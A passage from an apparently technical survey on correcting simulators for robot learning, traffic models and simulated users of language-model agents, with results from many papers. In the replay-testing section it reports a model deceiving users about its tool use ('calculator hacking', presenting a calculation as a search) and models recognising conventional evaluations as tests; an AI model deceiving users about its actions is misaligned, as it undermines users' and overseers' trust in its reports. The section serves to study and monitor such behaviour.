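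People who know the machine can suggest effects that no search would reach. HAZOP, a method of hazard analysis from the chemical industry, gives a team a set of prompts, such as "none", "more", "reverse" and "late", to apply to each function of a system. A team that applied "late" to "the brakes engage" would have noticed the missing delay before anyone fitted a friction coefficient. "Less" might suggest a wet floor, and "reverse" a robot that rolls backward on a ramp.

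For each suggested effect, the engineers can check whether the simulator can represent it. If it can't, they need a real experiment designed to bring the effect out, preferably with the robot on a tether or at low speed. Maintenance staff and operators should join the discussion, since they have often seen the odd behaviour already. The team will still miss some effects, and estimating the chance of a failure that nobody has seen is a separate problem. If an effect is too dangerous or expensive to test, the team should record that the simulator has not been tested under those conditions, so that nobody later takes the lack of residuals as a sign that it is accurate.

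## Adding learned corrections and rebuilding scenes

Once engineers know that the braking simulator lacks a delay, they can add it as a new parameter. They fit the delay and the friction together to stops from several speeds, and recover a delay of 0.2 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.5. This is the best repair when someone can name the missing effect and write an equation for it, because the equation has few numbers to fit and should also hold at speeds the engineers haven't tested.

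Engineers often have no usable equation for a physical effect. A model of crumpling cardboard, for example, may be too slow for training or need measurements that nobody has. Engineers can then train a neural network on real recordings to supply what the simulator leaves out, or have a network make the entire prediction.

| Repair | Equation | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Write the missing physics | $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; \theta, \eta)$ | Experiments that bring out the effect |
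| Correct the forces | $M\ddot q + h = \tau + \tau_\phi(q, \dot q, \tau)$ | Recorded motion and motor torques |
| Correct the next state | $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + g_\phi(s_t, a_t)$ | Real states, actions and one-step residuals |
| Correct the action | $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t + \Delta a_\phi(s_t, a_t))$ | Real runs, plus simulated ones to match them |
| Replace the simulator | $\hat s_{t+1} = F_\phi(s_t, a_t)$ | Many simulated runs, then real ones |

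In these equations, $f$ is the existing simulator, $\eta$ holds the parameters of the new mechanism, and $\phi$ holds a network's weights. In the second row, $q$ is the joint angles, $M$ the masses and inertias, $h$ the known forces such as gravity, and $\tau$ the motor torques.

### Forces, next states or actions

To train a force correction, engineers calculate the force that would explain the recorded motion and subtract the forces already in the simulator. This is difficult because accelerations calculated from joint angles are noisy. Dao and Fern's network for the spring on the robot's leg was a force correction, though they fitted it by comparing distributions. The physics engine still handles contact after the correction is applied, so the robot's foot stays above the floor.

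A correction to the next state is easier to train, because you can fit it directly to the simulator's one-step prediction errors. But the correction bypasses the physics engine, so it can push a foot through the floor or give the robot speed that no force produced.

When a correction changes only the action, the physics engine still computes what happens next, and engineers don't need access to its internal parameters. However, the corrected simulator can only produce behavior that some action could already produce. For example, if it models a box as rigid, no change to the arm's commands will make the box crumple.

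Any of these networks also needs the right inputs. Suppose engineers record equal numbers of stops from 5 and 10 metres per second, and train a correction that receives only the robot's speed and the brake command. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to start slowing after the command, so it stays at 5 metres per second for that long in the slower stops, but is already braking hard when it passes through that speed in the faster ones. It isn't slowing at all in about 77% of the recorded moments when the brake is on and its speed is within 0.1 metres per second of 5. A network that learns the average will therefore predict about a quarter of full braking whenever the robot brakes through that speed. Adding the last few commands to the network's inputs solves the problem.

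### Grounded action transformation

Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, corrected actions to speed up the walk of the NAO, a small humanoid robot that plays in robot football competitions. They used two networks. The forward model, $f$, learns from real recordings which joint angles the robot reaches after each action. The inverse model, $f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}$, learns from simulated runs which action takes the simulated robot to given joint angles. At every simulated step, the program replaces the policy's action $a_t$ with

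$$\hat a_t = f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}\big(s_t, f(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

Suppose the policy commands a knee to bend to 30 degrees. The simulated knee gets there in one step, but the real knee only reaches 27. The forward model predicts 27, and the inverse model supplies a command that takes the simulated knee to 27. The policy now trains with a knee as slow as the real one, although nobody has found out why the real one is slow.

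Hanna and Stone started from a walk that teams had used in recent championship games. They recorded 15 real walks, trained the networks, and used 30,000 simulated walks to improve the gait over ten generations. They then tried the best gait from each generation five times on the robot and counted a gait as unstable if the robot fell. One round took only 65 real walks in total. The robot's speed rose from 19.5 centimetres per second to 26.3 with one simulator and 26.9 with another. A second round with the first simulator raised the speed to about 28 centimetres per second, a total gain of 43%.

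These speeds are from the best of up to ten gaits, so luck probably raised them somewhat. But luck alone is unlikely to explain gains of a third or more.

In *Grounded action transformation for sim-to-real reinforcement learning* (2021), Hanna, Desai and colleagues retrain the correction on fresh data after each round, because the new policy reaches states that the old recordings don't cover.

They also found that the method can fail when outcomes depend heavily on chance. The forward model predicts only the most likely outcome. If a real foot slips on one step in ten, the simulated foot never slips, and the policy may learn a gait that makes the robot fall when its foot slips. They developed a version that allows for random outcomes. On a rough surface, the new version learned a fast, stable walk, while the original found no stable one.

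### ASAP's delta-action model

*ASAP* (2025) uses action corrections for agile whole-body movements of humanoid robots. It begins by replaying recorded real actions in the simulator, where the robot drifts away from its recorded path. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, adds a correction $\Delta a_t$ to each recorded action $a_t^r$ to bring the simulated robot back:

$$s_{t+1} = f^{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t^r + \Delta a_t)$$

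The reward is highest when the simulated body matches the recording. Body position has a weight of 1.0, while rotation, velocity and angular velocity each have 0.5. A penalty with a weight of 0.2 discourages large corrections, and another with a weight of 0.01 discourages sudden changes between steps.

This design needs no inverse model. Because the reward covers many steps, the network can learn to make a correction at one step that prevents an error at a later one. When engineers retrain the robot's main policy, they add the correction to that policy's actions instead of to the recorded ones. They apply it only in the simulator, because the real robot already has the effects that the correction imitates.

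Like a fitted parameter, the correction can match the recordings for the wrong reason. If the simulated torso is too light, for instance, the network might compensate by weakening the legs. That could reproduce the recorded jumps but fail when the robot bends down or picks something up.

### Fitting parameters and a correction together

The method in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* estimates the simulator's parameters and its remaining errors at the same time:

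$$s_{t+1} = f_\psi(s_t, a_t \mid e) + g_\phi(s_t, a_t \mid e) + \epsilon$$

Here $\psi$ represents parameters such as mass and friction, $e$ is the terrain, $g_\phi$ is the correction and $\epsilon$ is noise. The correction also accounts for errors in the robot's terrain map, because depth sensors can measure rough outdoor ground inaccurately.

The estimation network trains in simulation, where the program varies the parameters, shifts the robot's readings and changes the height of the terrain, all within set ranges. The network learns to identify which changes produced each run. Given two seconds of real driving, it returns many plausible combinations of changes, and the policy trains across them.

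The correction can therefore take only the forms that the engineers planned for. For each group of readings, such as linear velocity, it consists of a constant offset and a noise level. For the terrain, it is a map of height errors of up to 10 centimetres. The correction would have to represent any other kind of effect as one of these.

The real-world test used a Jackal, a four-wheeled robot, with a broken front-left axle. It drove figure-eight courses indoors and at three outdoor sites with snow, mud and wet grass. The network correctly estimated zero damping at the broken wheel, as if the wheel were spinning freely. Every controller completed every indoor course, so only the outdoor results are useful for comparing them. Each controller made nine attempts at each outdoor site, for a total of 27.

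| How the policy adapted | Outdoor success | Courses completed |
|---|---|---|
| Real driving data only | 26% | 7 of 27 |
| Simulator with fitted parameters | 52% | 14 of 27 |
| Simulator with fitted parameters and correction | 70% | 19 of 27 |

The full method clearly beat training on real data alone. The learned correction's contribution is less certain, because the evidence for it is a difference of five courses in its favor. If the correction had no effect, a difference that large in either direction would still occur about one time in four. The robot also turned much more smoothly with the correction, which is further evidence that it helped.

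In tests where a second simulator stood in for reality, removing the correction lowered the score for all five robots on both types of terrain, by 0.03 to 0.34 on a scale of 0 to 1. However, the researchers had added random noise to that simulator, and noise is one of the things the correction can represent.

The paper warns that a short run may not separate the parameters from the correction, so nobody should read the estimates as physical measurements.

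### Learned world models

A world model is a network that predicts the results of actions without a physics engine. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) trains one on simulated runs and then refines it on real ones. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers. A dynamics network predicts how those numbers will change, and two more networks estimate how well the task is going. The robot plans by trying out many action sequences in the model.

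After each batch of real runs, only the dynamics network trains further. It learns to reduce the error

$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{T} \big\lVert \hat z_{t+i+1} - E(o_{t+i+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\hat z$ is the prediction. The other networks stay fixed because a peg's distance from its hole means the same thing in simulation and in reality. When the researchers let the encoder change as well, the robot's performance collapsed, since the networks that judge progress then received inputs unlike any they had trained on.

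One test used a four-legged robot on a slippery slope. Before refinement, the model predicted that a foot would hold when in reality it slipped. After refinement, it predicted the slip, and its average error on a real run not used in training fell from 0.076 to 0.019. But the refined model doesn't show what was wrong with the original simulator, so engineers can't easily use it to repair the simulator.

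### How learned corrections go wrong

A learned correction is reliable only near its training data, and policy training tends to lead the policy to states where the correction is unreliable. *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) describes the worst cases, in which the policy exploits an inaccuracy in the simulator and learns behaviour very different from anything that would work on the real robot.

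Suppose the braking simulator has the right friction but no delay, and a network learns how much to add to each stopping distance. Its training data only covers stops from speeds up to 5 metres per second. The correction is 1 metre at that speed, and the network's output stays at 1 metre for anything faster. At 10 metres per second, the robot stops in 11.2 metres in the corrected simulator and 12.2 metres in reality. If the reward favours fast deliveries, the policy will learn to drive fast and brake as late as the simulator allows, so the real robot will hit the obstacle.

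More varied training data help. *Simulation Distillation* adds bad actions to its simulated runs so that the model also trains on mistakes, recoveries and failed attempts. This is much harder on a real robot, where the same actions could break something.

Engineers can also estimate the correction's uncertainty by training several networks on different parts of the data and comparing their outputs. Where the outputs differ widely, the program can lower the reward or end the simulated run, so that the policy learns to avoid those states. The networks may still make the same error, especially if they all lack the same input.

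Limiting the size of learned corrections reduces the damage a bad one can do. *ASAP* penalizes large corrections, and *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* restricts both parameters and corrections to plausible ranges. A correction that keeps reaching its limit is worth investigating, as is a fitted parameter stuck at its bound.

Physical laws are a stronger restraint on learned corrections because they also apply where there are no data. Engineers can require a friction correction to oppose the motion, so that it can never add energy, and allow contact forces only between objects that touch. Choosing the right law takes care, because a rule that no correction may add energy would suit a missing damper but would rule out a missing spring that was already stretched.

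Some methods relax these safeguards to make learning easier. The calibration method for the Jackal also trains a second policy that narrows the range of simulated conditions. Both policies are trained to maximise reward, so the second can favour conditions in which the robot does well. This bias is limited because the policy can only move conditions closer to their average, but the narrowed conditions are still unsuitable for estimating how often the robot will fail.

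### Correcting predictions afterwards

Engineers can also leave the simulator unchanged and correct its output. In *Ready from Day 1*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models on simulated data to predict how much stock would arrive in Amazon's warehouse network. They then fitted a straight line relating the forecasts to early real observations and used it to adjust the forecasts. The table gives the average percentage error before and after the adjustment.

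| Forecasting model | Normal operation | Capacity target cut by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up separate forecasts for each product | 16.4% → 20.1% | 13.3% → 16.2% |
| Uses overall totals | 22.8% → 21.0% | 18.1% → 13.8% |
| Uses a summary of the mix of products | 15.2% → 9.8% | 11.1% → 6.9% |

The same straight-line correction cut one model's error by more than a third but raised the product-by-product model's error by more than a fifth. Wang and colleagues think the product-by-product model had a structural mismatch with reality that a straight line couldn't fix. Engineers should therefore test even a two-number correction on later data before using it.

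### Rebuilding a scene

All these corrections change what happens after an action. When a robot fails because it met a situation the simulator never contained, engineers need to rebuild that situation there. *F4R* does most of this automatically for objects on a table.

Someone first films the workspace with a phone for about five minutes. A technique called 3D Gaussian splatting turns the video into a cloud of small coloured blobs, which a computer can draw from new viewpoints. To get the scale right, the program lines the blobs up with a model of the robot arm, whose true size is known. The blobs have no solid surfaces, so every object also needs a mesh, a closed surface that the physics engine can use to calculate collisions.

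To make the mesh, the robot moves its wrist camera around the object and combines the depth images. One network fills in the parts the camera missed, and another adds the surface texture. Rebuilding the workspace takes 25 to 30 minutes, and each new object takes 5 to 10 minutes.

| Part of the scene | Where *F4R* gets it | What images may not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Depth images from many angles | Hidden sides, and the shape of transparent, shiny or very thin objects |
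| Appearance | Video and photographs | The look of the scene in different lighting |
| Articulation | A vision-language model's guess at the moving parts | The exact axis and limits of a hinge or drawer |
| Physical properties | Estimates stored with each object | Mass, friction, stiffness and hidden catches |

The properties in the last row matter most for correcting physics. As with the light bin and the drawer's damper in earlier examples, someone has to measure them directly, for instance by having the robot push or lift the object with a force sensor.

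### What F4R achieved

After rebuilding a scene, *F4R* creates many variations of it. It adapts successful real demonstrations to the new layouts, keeps the simulated runs that succeed, and trains the policy on those runs and the original real data. It then trains the policy with reinforcement learning in the rebuilt scenes. The loop depends on the diagnosis described earlier, which was usually right on the first attempt.

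The researchers tested four tasks: putting fruit in a basket, a cup on a coaster, a block in a drawer, and one bowl on another. Each percentage below comes from 80 real trials, 20 per task.

| Policy | Ordinary conditions | Failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| Retrained on an hour of new real demonstrations | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| Retrained in simulation with broad variations | 87.5% | 77.5% |
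| Retrained with *F4R* | 93.75% | 90% |

Success under failure conditions rose from 26.25% (21 of 80 trials) to 90% (72 of 80), without any new human demonstrations. Imitating the adapted demonstrations produced most of the gain, raising success to 83.75% before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without that step reached only 32.5%, because the original policy rarely produced successes it could learn from.

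The rebuilt scenes matched reality unevenly. Across 24 policies (eight tasks, each with three amounts of training data), simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.76. But one policy for hanging a cup on a rack succeeded in 80% of real trials and 20% of simulated ones. On bowl stacking, training on 50 demonstrations instead of 30 raised real success from 50% to 80%, while simulated success fell from 78% to 51%. The four tasks used to test retraining did not include the three with the largest gaps, so the main results come from scenes that matched reality relatively well.

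The cup-hanging scene would also pass *F4R*'s check on its own diagnoses, which rejects only scenes that are too easy.

The researchers repeated the whole loop three times on bowl stacking. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for 20 independent trials.

| Completed rounds | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| 1 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
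| 2 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 3 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 75% to nearly 100% |

The first round made a real difference. The later rounds together added three successes, and if they had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about a third of the time. The researchers would have needed roughly 75 trials at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement in success rate from 80% to 95%. The fruit task reached 20 successes in 20 trials after one round and stayed there, so it can't show whether later rounds help.

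In a separate two-round test, success at placing a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50% after the first round, then rose to 90% after the second. The researchers suggest that a targeted update can introduce new failures. With 20 trials, the initial fall could also be due to chance.

These experiments provide little evidence about corrected physics. In the failure conditions, objects were mainly turned 30 to 60 degrees, while in the ordinary conditions they were turned less than 30. New failures involving the order of the bowls, their placement and the lighting prompted the three bowl-stacking rounds. Mass and friction came from stored estimates, which *F4R* could vary but did not fit to the recorded failures. The policy improved because it practised in situations missing from its earlier training. To test a correction to the physics, the researchers would have to keep the layouts familiar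 and change something like the weight of the bowls.

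## Correcting simulated people

Many of the scenes that engineers rebuild contain people, who are harder to simulate than a floor or a cardboard box. Changing the robot's driving policy doesn't change the floor's friction, but it may change whether a pedestrian waits, steps aside or walks on. People also differ from one another, and their behavior changes as they get used to a machine. For example, pedestrians who find that a delivery robot always stops for them may start stepping out in front of it.

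A simulated person is a rule that gives the probability of each response:

$$p(u_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is what the person does next, $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, and $a_t$ is the machine's latest action. Recordings contain many examples of $u_t$, but only for actions that the old policy took. If the old policy always stopped the robot two metres from pedestrians, no recording shows how pedestrians react when a new policy stops it half a metre away.

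### Learning road users from driving logs

Many recent models of road users learn from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. Each example lasts 9.1 seconds and gives positions ten times a second. A model takes the map and the first 1.1 seconds and generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

Several of the leading models work much like language models. They use the map and everyone's recent motion to predict each road user's next movement from a fixed vocabulary of short movements. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains such a model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next movement in recorded drives. It then gets supervised training on drives it generates itself, because its small errors lead to positions that no recording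 contains. Reinforcement learning then refines the model, and a second round of that supervised training follows.

These models compute each movement from everyone's current positions, so the simulated cars respond when the tested car does something new. The recordings can't show whether real drivers would respond the same way.

*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) represents differences between drivers by giving each simulated road user a profile of four numbers, for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. Engineers can change one number without changing the others. In an early version, the speed setting worked mainly by stopping cars, and 76% of them stalled. The final version kept 95% of the real speed.

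### What the Waymo score measures

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, scores how realistic such models are. For each recorded scene, a model generates 32 possible futures. The scoring program measures ten features, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. For each feature, it makes a histogram of the simulated values and uses it to estimate how likely the recorded value was. If a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in the same range as the recorded speed, that moment scores about 0.25 for speed. The final score is a weighted average of the feature scores. Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains that drivers may do different things from the same starting point, but each recording contains only one outcome.

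Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, report a score of 0.7865, the highest in their comparison, but the next model has 0.7864.

| Simulated traffic | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.399 |
| Lu and colleagues' adjustable drivers | 0.715 |
| Leading models of 2025 and 2026 | 0.785 to 0.787 |
| The recorded drives themselves | 0.833 |

The leading entries have closed about 89% of the gap in score between constant velocity and the recorded drives. SUMO, a simulator with hand-written traffic rules, scored 0.653 on the slightly different 2024 version of the benchmark, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Waymo held no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain active, according to its *Challenges* page.

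Differences in the third or fourth decimal place of leaderboard scores may mean little. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, sampled 5,000 recorded scenes and found collisions in 4.2% of the trajectories and cars off the road in 16.3%. Since the data show ordinary driving, nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors. After Cornelisse deleted every collision and off-road event, the recorded human drives scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

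The score also records only whether each simulated future contains a collision. Adding one collision to each of the 32 futures cut a perfect copy's score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every moment of a single future barely changed it. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as the training reward, so a model trained this way may learn the labelling errors along with the driving.

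Entrants must also simulate the self-driving car, so the score doesn't test how the traffic responds to someone else's driving policy. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues ran that test on another dataset. When each of two outside planners controlled the car, the share of physically feasible motion fell from 95% to 89% and 88%, and the car collided with simulated traffic in 10% and 13% of cases. The traffic therefore stays fairly plausible around a car driven by an unfamiliar planner. But nobody recorded real drivers meeting those planners in the same scenes, so the test can't show that the simulated traffic reacts as real drivers would.

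### Rare and dangerous behaviour

Suppose real drivers run a red light once in 10,000 crossings, and simulated drivers never do. This error barely affects an average over all crossings, but a self-driving car tested in the simulator never meets a driver who runs a red light.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that models fitted to ordinary traffic match common behaviour well but drastically underestimate rare, dangerous behaviour. A high realism score doesn't rule this out. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than models that scored lower. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) also counts abnormal events among all moving road users, because the Waymo score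 covers only selected ones.

Crash statistics can supply some of the information missing from the logs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) gives simulated drivers several kinds of human error, each with its own probability. It simulates traffic, compares the mix of crash types with real statistics, adjusts the probabilities and repeats. Repetition is necessary because doubling an error's probability doesn't always double the crashes it causes.

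*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that the simulated mix of crashes closely matches the one in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The method adjusts the simulator to match this kind of statistic, so the agreement mainly shows that the fitting worked. Different combinations of errors might produce the same mix, just as different pairs of friction and delay gave the braking robot the same stopping distance.

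*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) observes that simulated crashes often leave out the moment when a driver notices the danger and brakes or swerves. A simulator without that reaction would produce crashes that real drivers would have avoided, which might lead a team to make its car too cautious. The paper's method looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

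### Simulated users of language-model agents

Developers also test customer-service agents and other assistants with simulated users. Usually, a second language model plays the customer, following a written description of what the customer wants.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of airline and shop agents. They compared these people with 31 language models playing the same customers. The agent was the same throughout.

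Their index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six comparisons. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how much information users give at a time, how they seek clarification and how they react to mistakes. The other two cover the agent's success rate and the ratings users give it. The human benchmark, which measures how well separate groups of people agreed, was 92.7. The best simulator scored 76.0.

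The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave their details up front, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people would object. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. When Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty, success rates with twelve general-purpose models as customers differed from those with people by 10 to 17 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 8 points between separate groups of people.

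Generally more capable language models did not reliably simulate users more realistically in this study, though newer models may do better. Special training didn't guarantee realism either, since four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2, while an ordinary model with seven billion parameters scored 69.5.

The human customers in this study were also acting, as paid volunteers following instructions. Someone who has really lost a flight booking may be angrier or less clear. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also compared people with simulated users in nearly identical conversations, and found significant differences and some similarities.

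To calibrate a simulated user, developers can train it on the user's side of recorded conversations. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, minimise

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_t \log p_\phi(u_t \mid x, y^*, h_t, a_t)$$

where $x$ is the task, $y^*$ is the correct result and $\phi$ holds the simulator's weights. The loss is low when the simulator gives a high probability to what the user really wrote next. The simulator sees the correct result so that it can object to a wrong answer, which uncalibrated simulators often accept.

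### How errors add up over a conversation

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a simulated user can distort a policy's score:

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over a conversation of $H$ turns, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one turn. The simulator's error at turn $i$, $\delta_i$, is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible reply, averaged over the conversations that real users have with this policy.

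The factor $H-i$ appears because a wrong reply changes the rest of the conversation. In a conversation of 20 turns, an error at the first turn can affect 20 rewards, while an error at the last can affect only one. If the error is the same at every turn, the limit becomes

$$R_{\max}\,\delta\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

which grows roughly with the square of the length. For example, suppose real users accept a wrong answer 10% of the time and simulated users accept it 11% of the time. Acceptance and rejection each differ by 0.01, so $\delta = 0.02$. The table assumes this error at every turn and rewards between 0 and 1.

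| Turns | Limit on the error, reward at every turn | As a share of the highest possible total | Limit on the error, one reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 6% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 21% | 0.4 |

The last column follows from the same proof. When the only reward comes at the end, an error at any turn can affect only that reward, so the limit grows in proportion to the length. This case applies to an assistant that either solves a problem or doesn't.

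These limits describe the worst case. Real errors may be much smaller, because a user who repeats a request can bring the conversation back on course. The definition of $\delta_i$ also requires conversations between real users and the policy under test. Before release, developers have only the old policy's conversations, so they can't use the formula to guarantee anything about a new policy.

Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to tutor students in mathematics and edit documents, in conversations of up to seven rounds. For editing, they used BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100.

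| Training | Mathematics, correct answers | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Fixed recorded conversations | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Uncalibrated simulated user | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Calibrated simulated user | 91.5% | 34.6 |

In editing, training with an uncalibrated simulated user left the model worse than no training. Training with a calibrated one made it better than no training, but only slightly better than training on fixed conversations. In mathematics, calibration improved results by 2.2 points, which is less than the uncalibrated results varied between runs.

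A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the "human" replies for calibration and played the users in the final test, so no people took part. The experiment therefore shows that a policy does better when its training users resemble its test users, but not that the calibrated users resemble people. Both tasks give one reward at the end, and the researchers did not test how the error grows with conversation length.

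### Replaying production conversations

Developers can avoid simulating the user by testing only the model's next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI samples recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations to see how well the test predicted the model's behaviour.

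OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. When a rate changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

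For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the real rates. In 11 of 20 categories, replay was closer than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but it was no better overall. Its advantage was in the categories whose rates changed substantially, where it was closer in 8 of 11.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the test set-up. They attributed most of the largest errors to the set-up. Without those errors, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by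 a factor of about 2.5.

Replay preserves users' own words, their mix of topics and the context of each request, which makes the test hard to recognise. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations.

It loses everything that would have happened next. Suppose the old assistant asked which of two files to edit, and the user answered "the second one". If the new assistant edits the first file without asking, that answer no longer makes sense. The log stops being valid once the tested system acts differently, just as a recorded car drives into one that has braked. The earlier part of the conversation has a similar problem, because the old model wrote the assistant's side of it.

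Williams and colleagues stop the simulation after one reply. They say that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. That may be because successive GPT-5 models behave alike and the checks cover only one reply at a time. They don't claim that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Simulating an agent that uses tools takes more than one reply, because each step depends on files and programs. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge comparing a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% of the time with them, about the rate expected from guessing. A response can still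 look real and be wrong, and the original conversation helps less when the new model takes a very different path.

Rare failures are another limit, since OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Outside researchers also lack the private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

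### Responses that nobody recorded

Two simulated users could answer the old assistant's questions in exactly the same way but react differently when a new assistant edits a file without asking. One checks the result, and the other accepts it. If the old assistant always asked first, its logs fit both users equally well, however many conversations they contain, so calibrating on those logs can't show which user is more realistic.

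The uncertainty can be large. Suppose the new assistant behaves like the old one in 70% of conversations, and 80% of those succeed. In the other 30%, it does something the old assistant never did. Without an assumption about how users respond, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. A calibrated simulator would give a single figure in that range, but only by assuming that people respond to the new behaviour much as they did to similar old behaviour.

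Recorded conversations held out from calibration can test how the simulator responds to the old policy's actions. This is enough to reject a simulated customer who never complains. Replaying recorded requests to a new model can also estimate how often it gives a bad reply, because that needs no response from the user.

The old policy may have occasionally tried the new behaviour, since language models can answer the same request in different ways. Those cases show how people responded, but developers should compare the old and new behaviour on similar requests. If the old assistant skipped its clarifying question only when the request was already clear, its users' satisfaction is little evidence of how people would respond if it skipped the question on unclear requests.

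Where the logs contain no such cases, developers have to observe how real people respond to the new policy. For a low-risk change to an assistant, they can give the new version to a small random share of users and recalibrate the simulator on their responses. For a self-driving car, the first trials might take place on a closed track or with a safety driver. A short trial records only first reactions, so it would miss pedestrians who start stepping out in front of the car after a month of watching it stop.

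## Whether repeated correction converges

A new policy produces recordings that the old one could never have produced, even if all it meets is a floor and a brake. Even so, after enough correction rounds, something may stop changing, and there are four candidates:

- The simulator's parameters may settle on fixed values.
- Its prediction error may fall to the level of the measurement noise, at least for what the current policy does.
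- The policy may stop changing.
- The real machine's performance may stop improving.

Any of these can happen without the others. Estimates of friction and delay can keep shifting between pairs that give the same stopping distance, while the predictions stay equally good. A policy network's weights can keep changing while the robot moves in the same way. Performance can also level off well below what the machine could achieve, and a flat performance curve looks the same whether or not the machine has reached its limit.

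### Each policy changes the data

Ordinary curve fitting assumes that future data will resemble the data used for the fit. That assumption may fail in a correction round, because the simulator shapes the policy and the policy determines which data come next.

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) explains how collecting data only once can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the one that collected the data. The simulator may be badly wrong about states that rarely appear in the recordings. If it is too pessimistic about them, the new policy avoids them and at worst misses an opportunity, but if it is too optimistic, training steers the policy straight to them.

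Recording every state and action equally often would prevent this, but that is practical for few machines. The helicopter in Ross and Bagnell's experiments has a state of 21 numbers. Even with only ten levels for each number, there would be $10^{21}$ states to visit, and many would involve a crash.

### Half exploration, half current policy

Ross and Bagnell's method instead collects new data in every round, from two sources.

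1. Train a policy in the current simulator.
2. Record a batch of real transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. For each one, toss a coin. On heads, take it from an exploration source chosen in advance. On tails, take it from a run of the current policy.
3. Add the batch to the recordings from all earlier rounds.
4. Fit the simulator to the whole collection.
5. Return to the first step.

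The exploration source might be an expert's demonstrations, the machine's intended path with added noise, or an existing controller with random changes to its actions.

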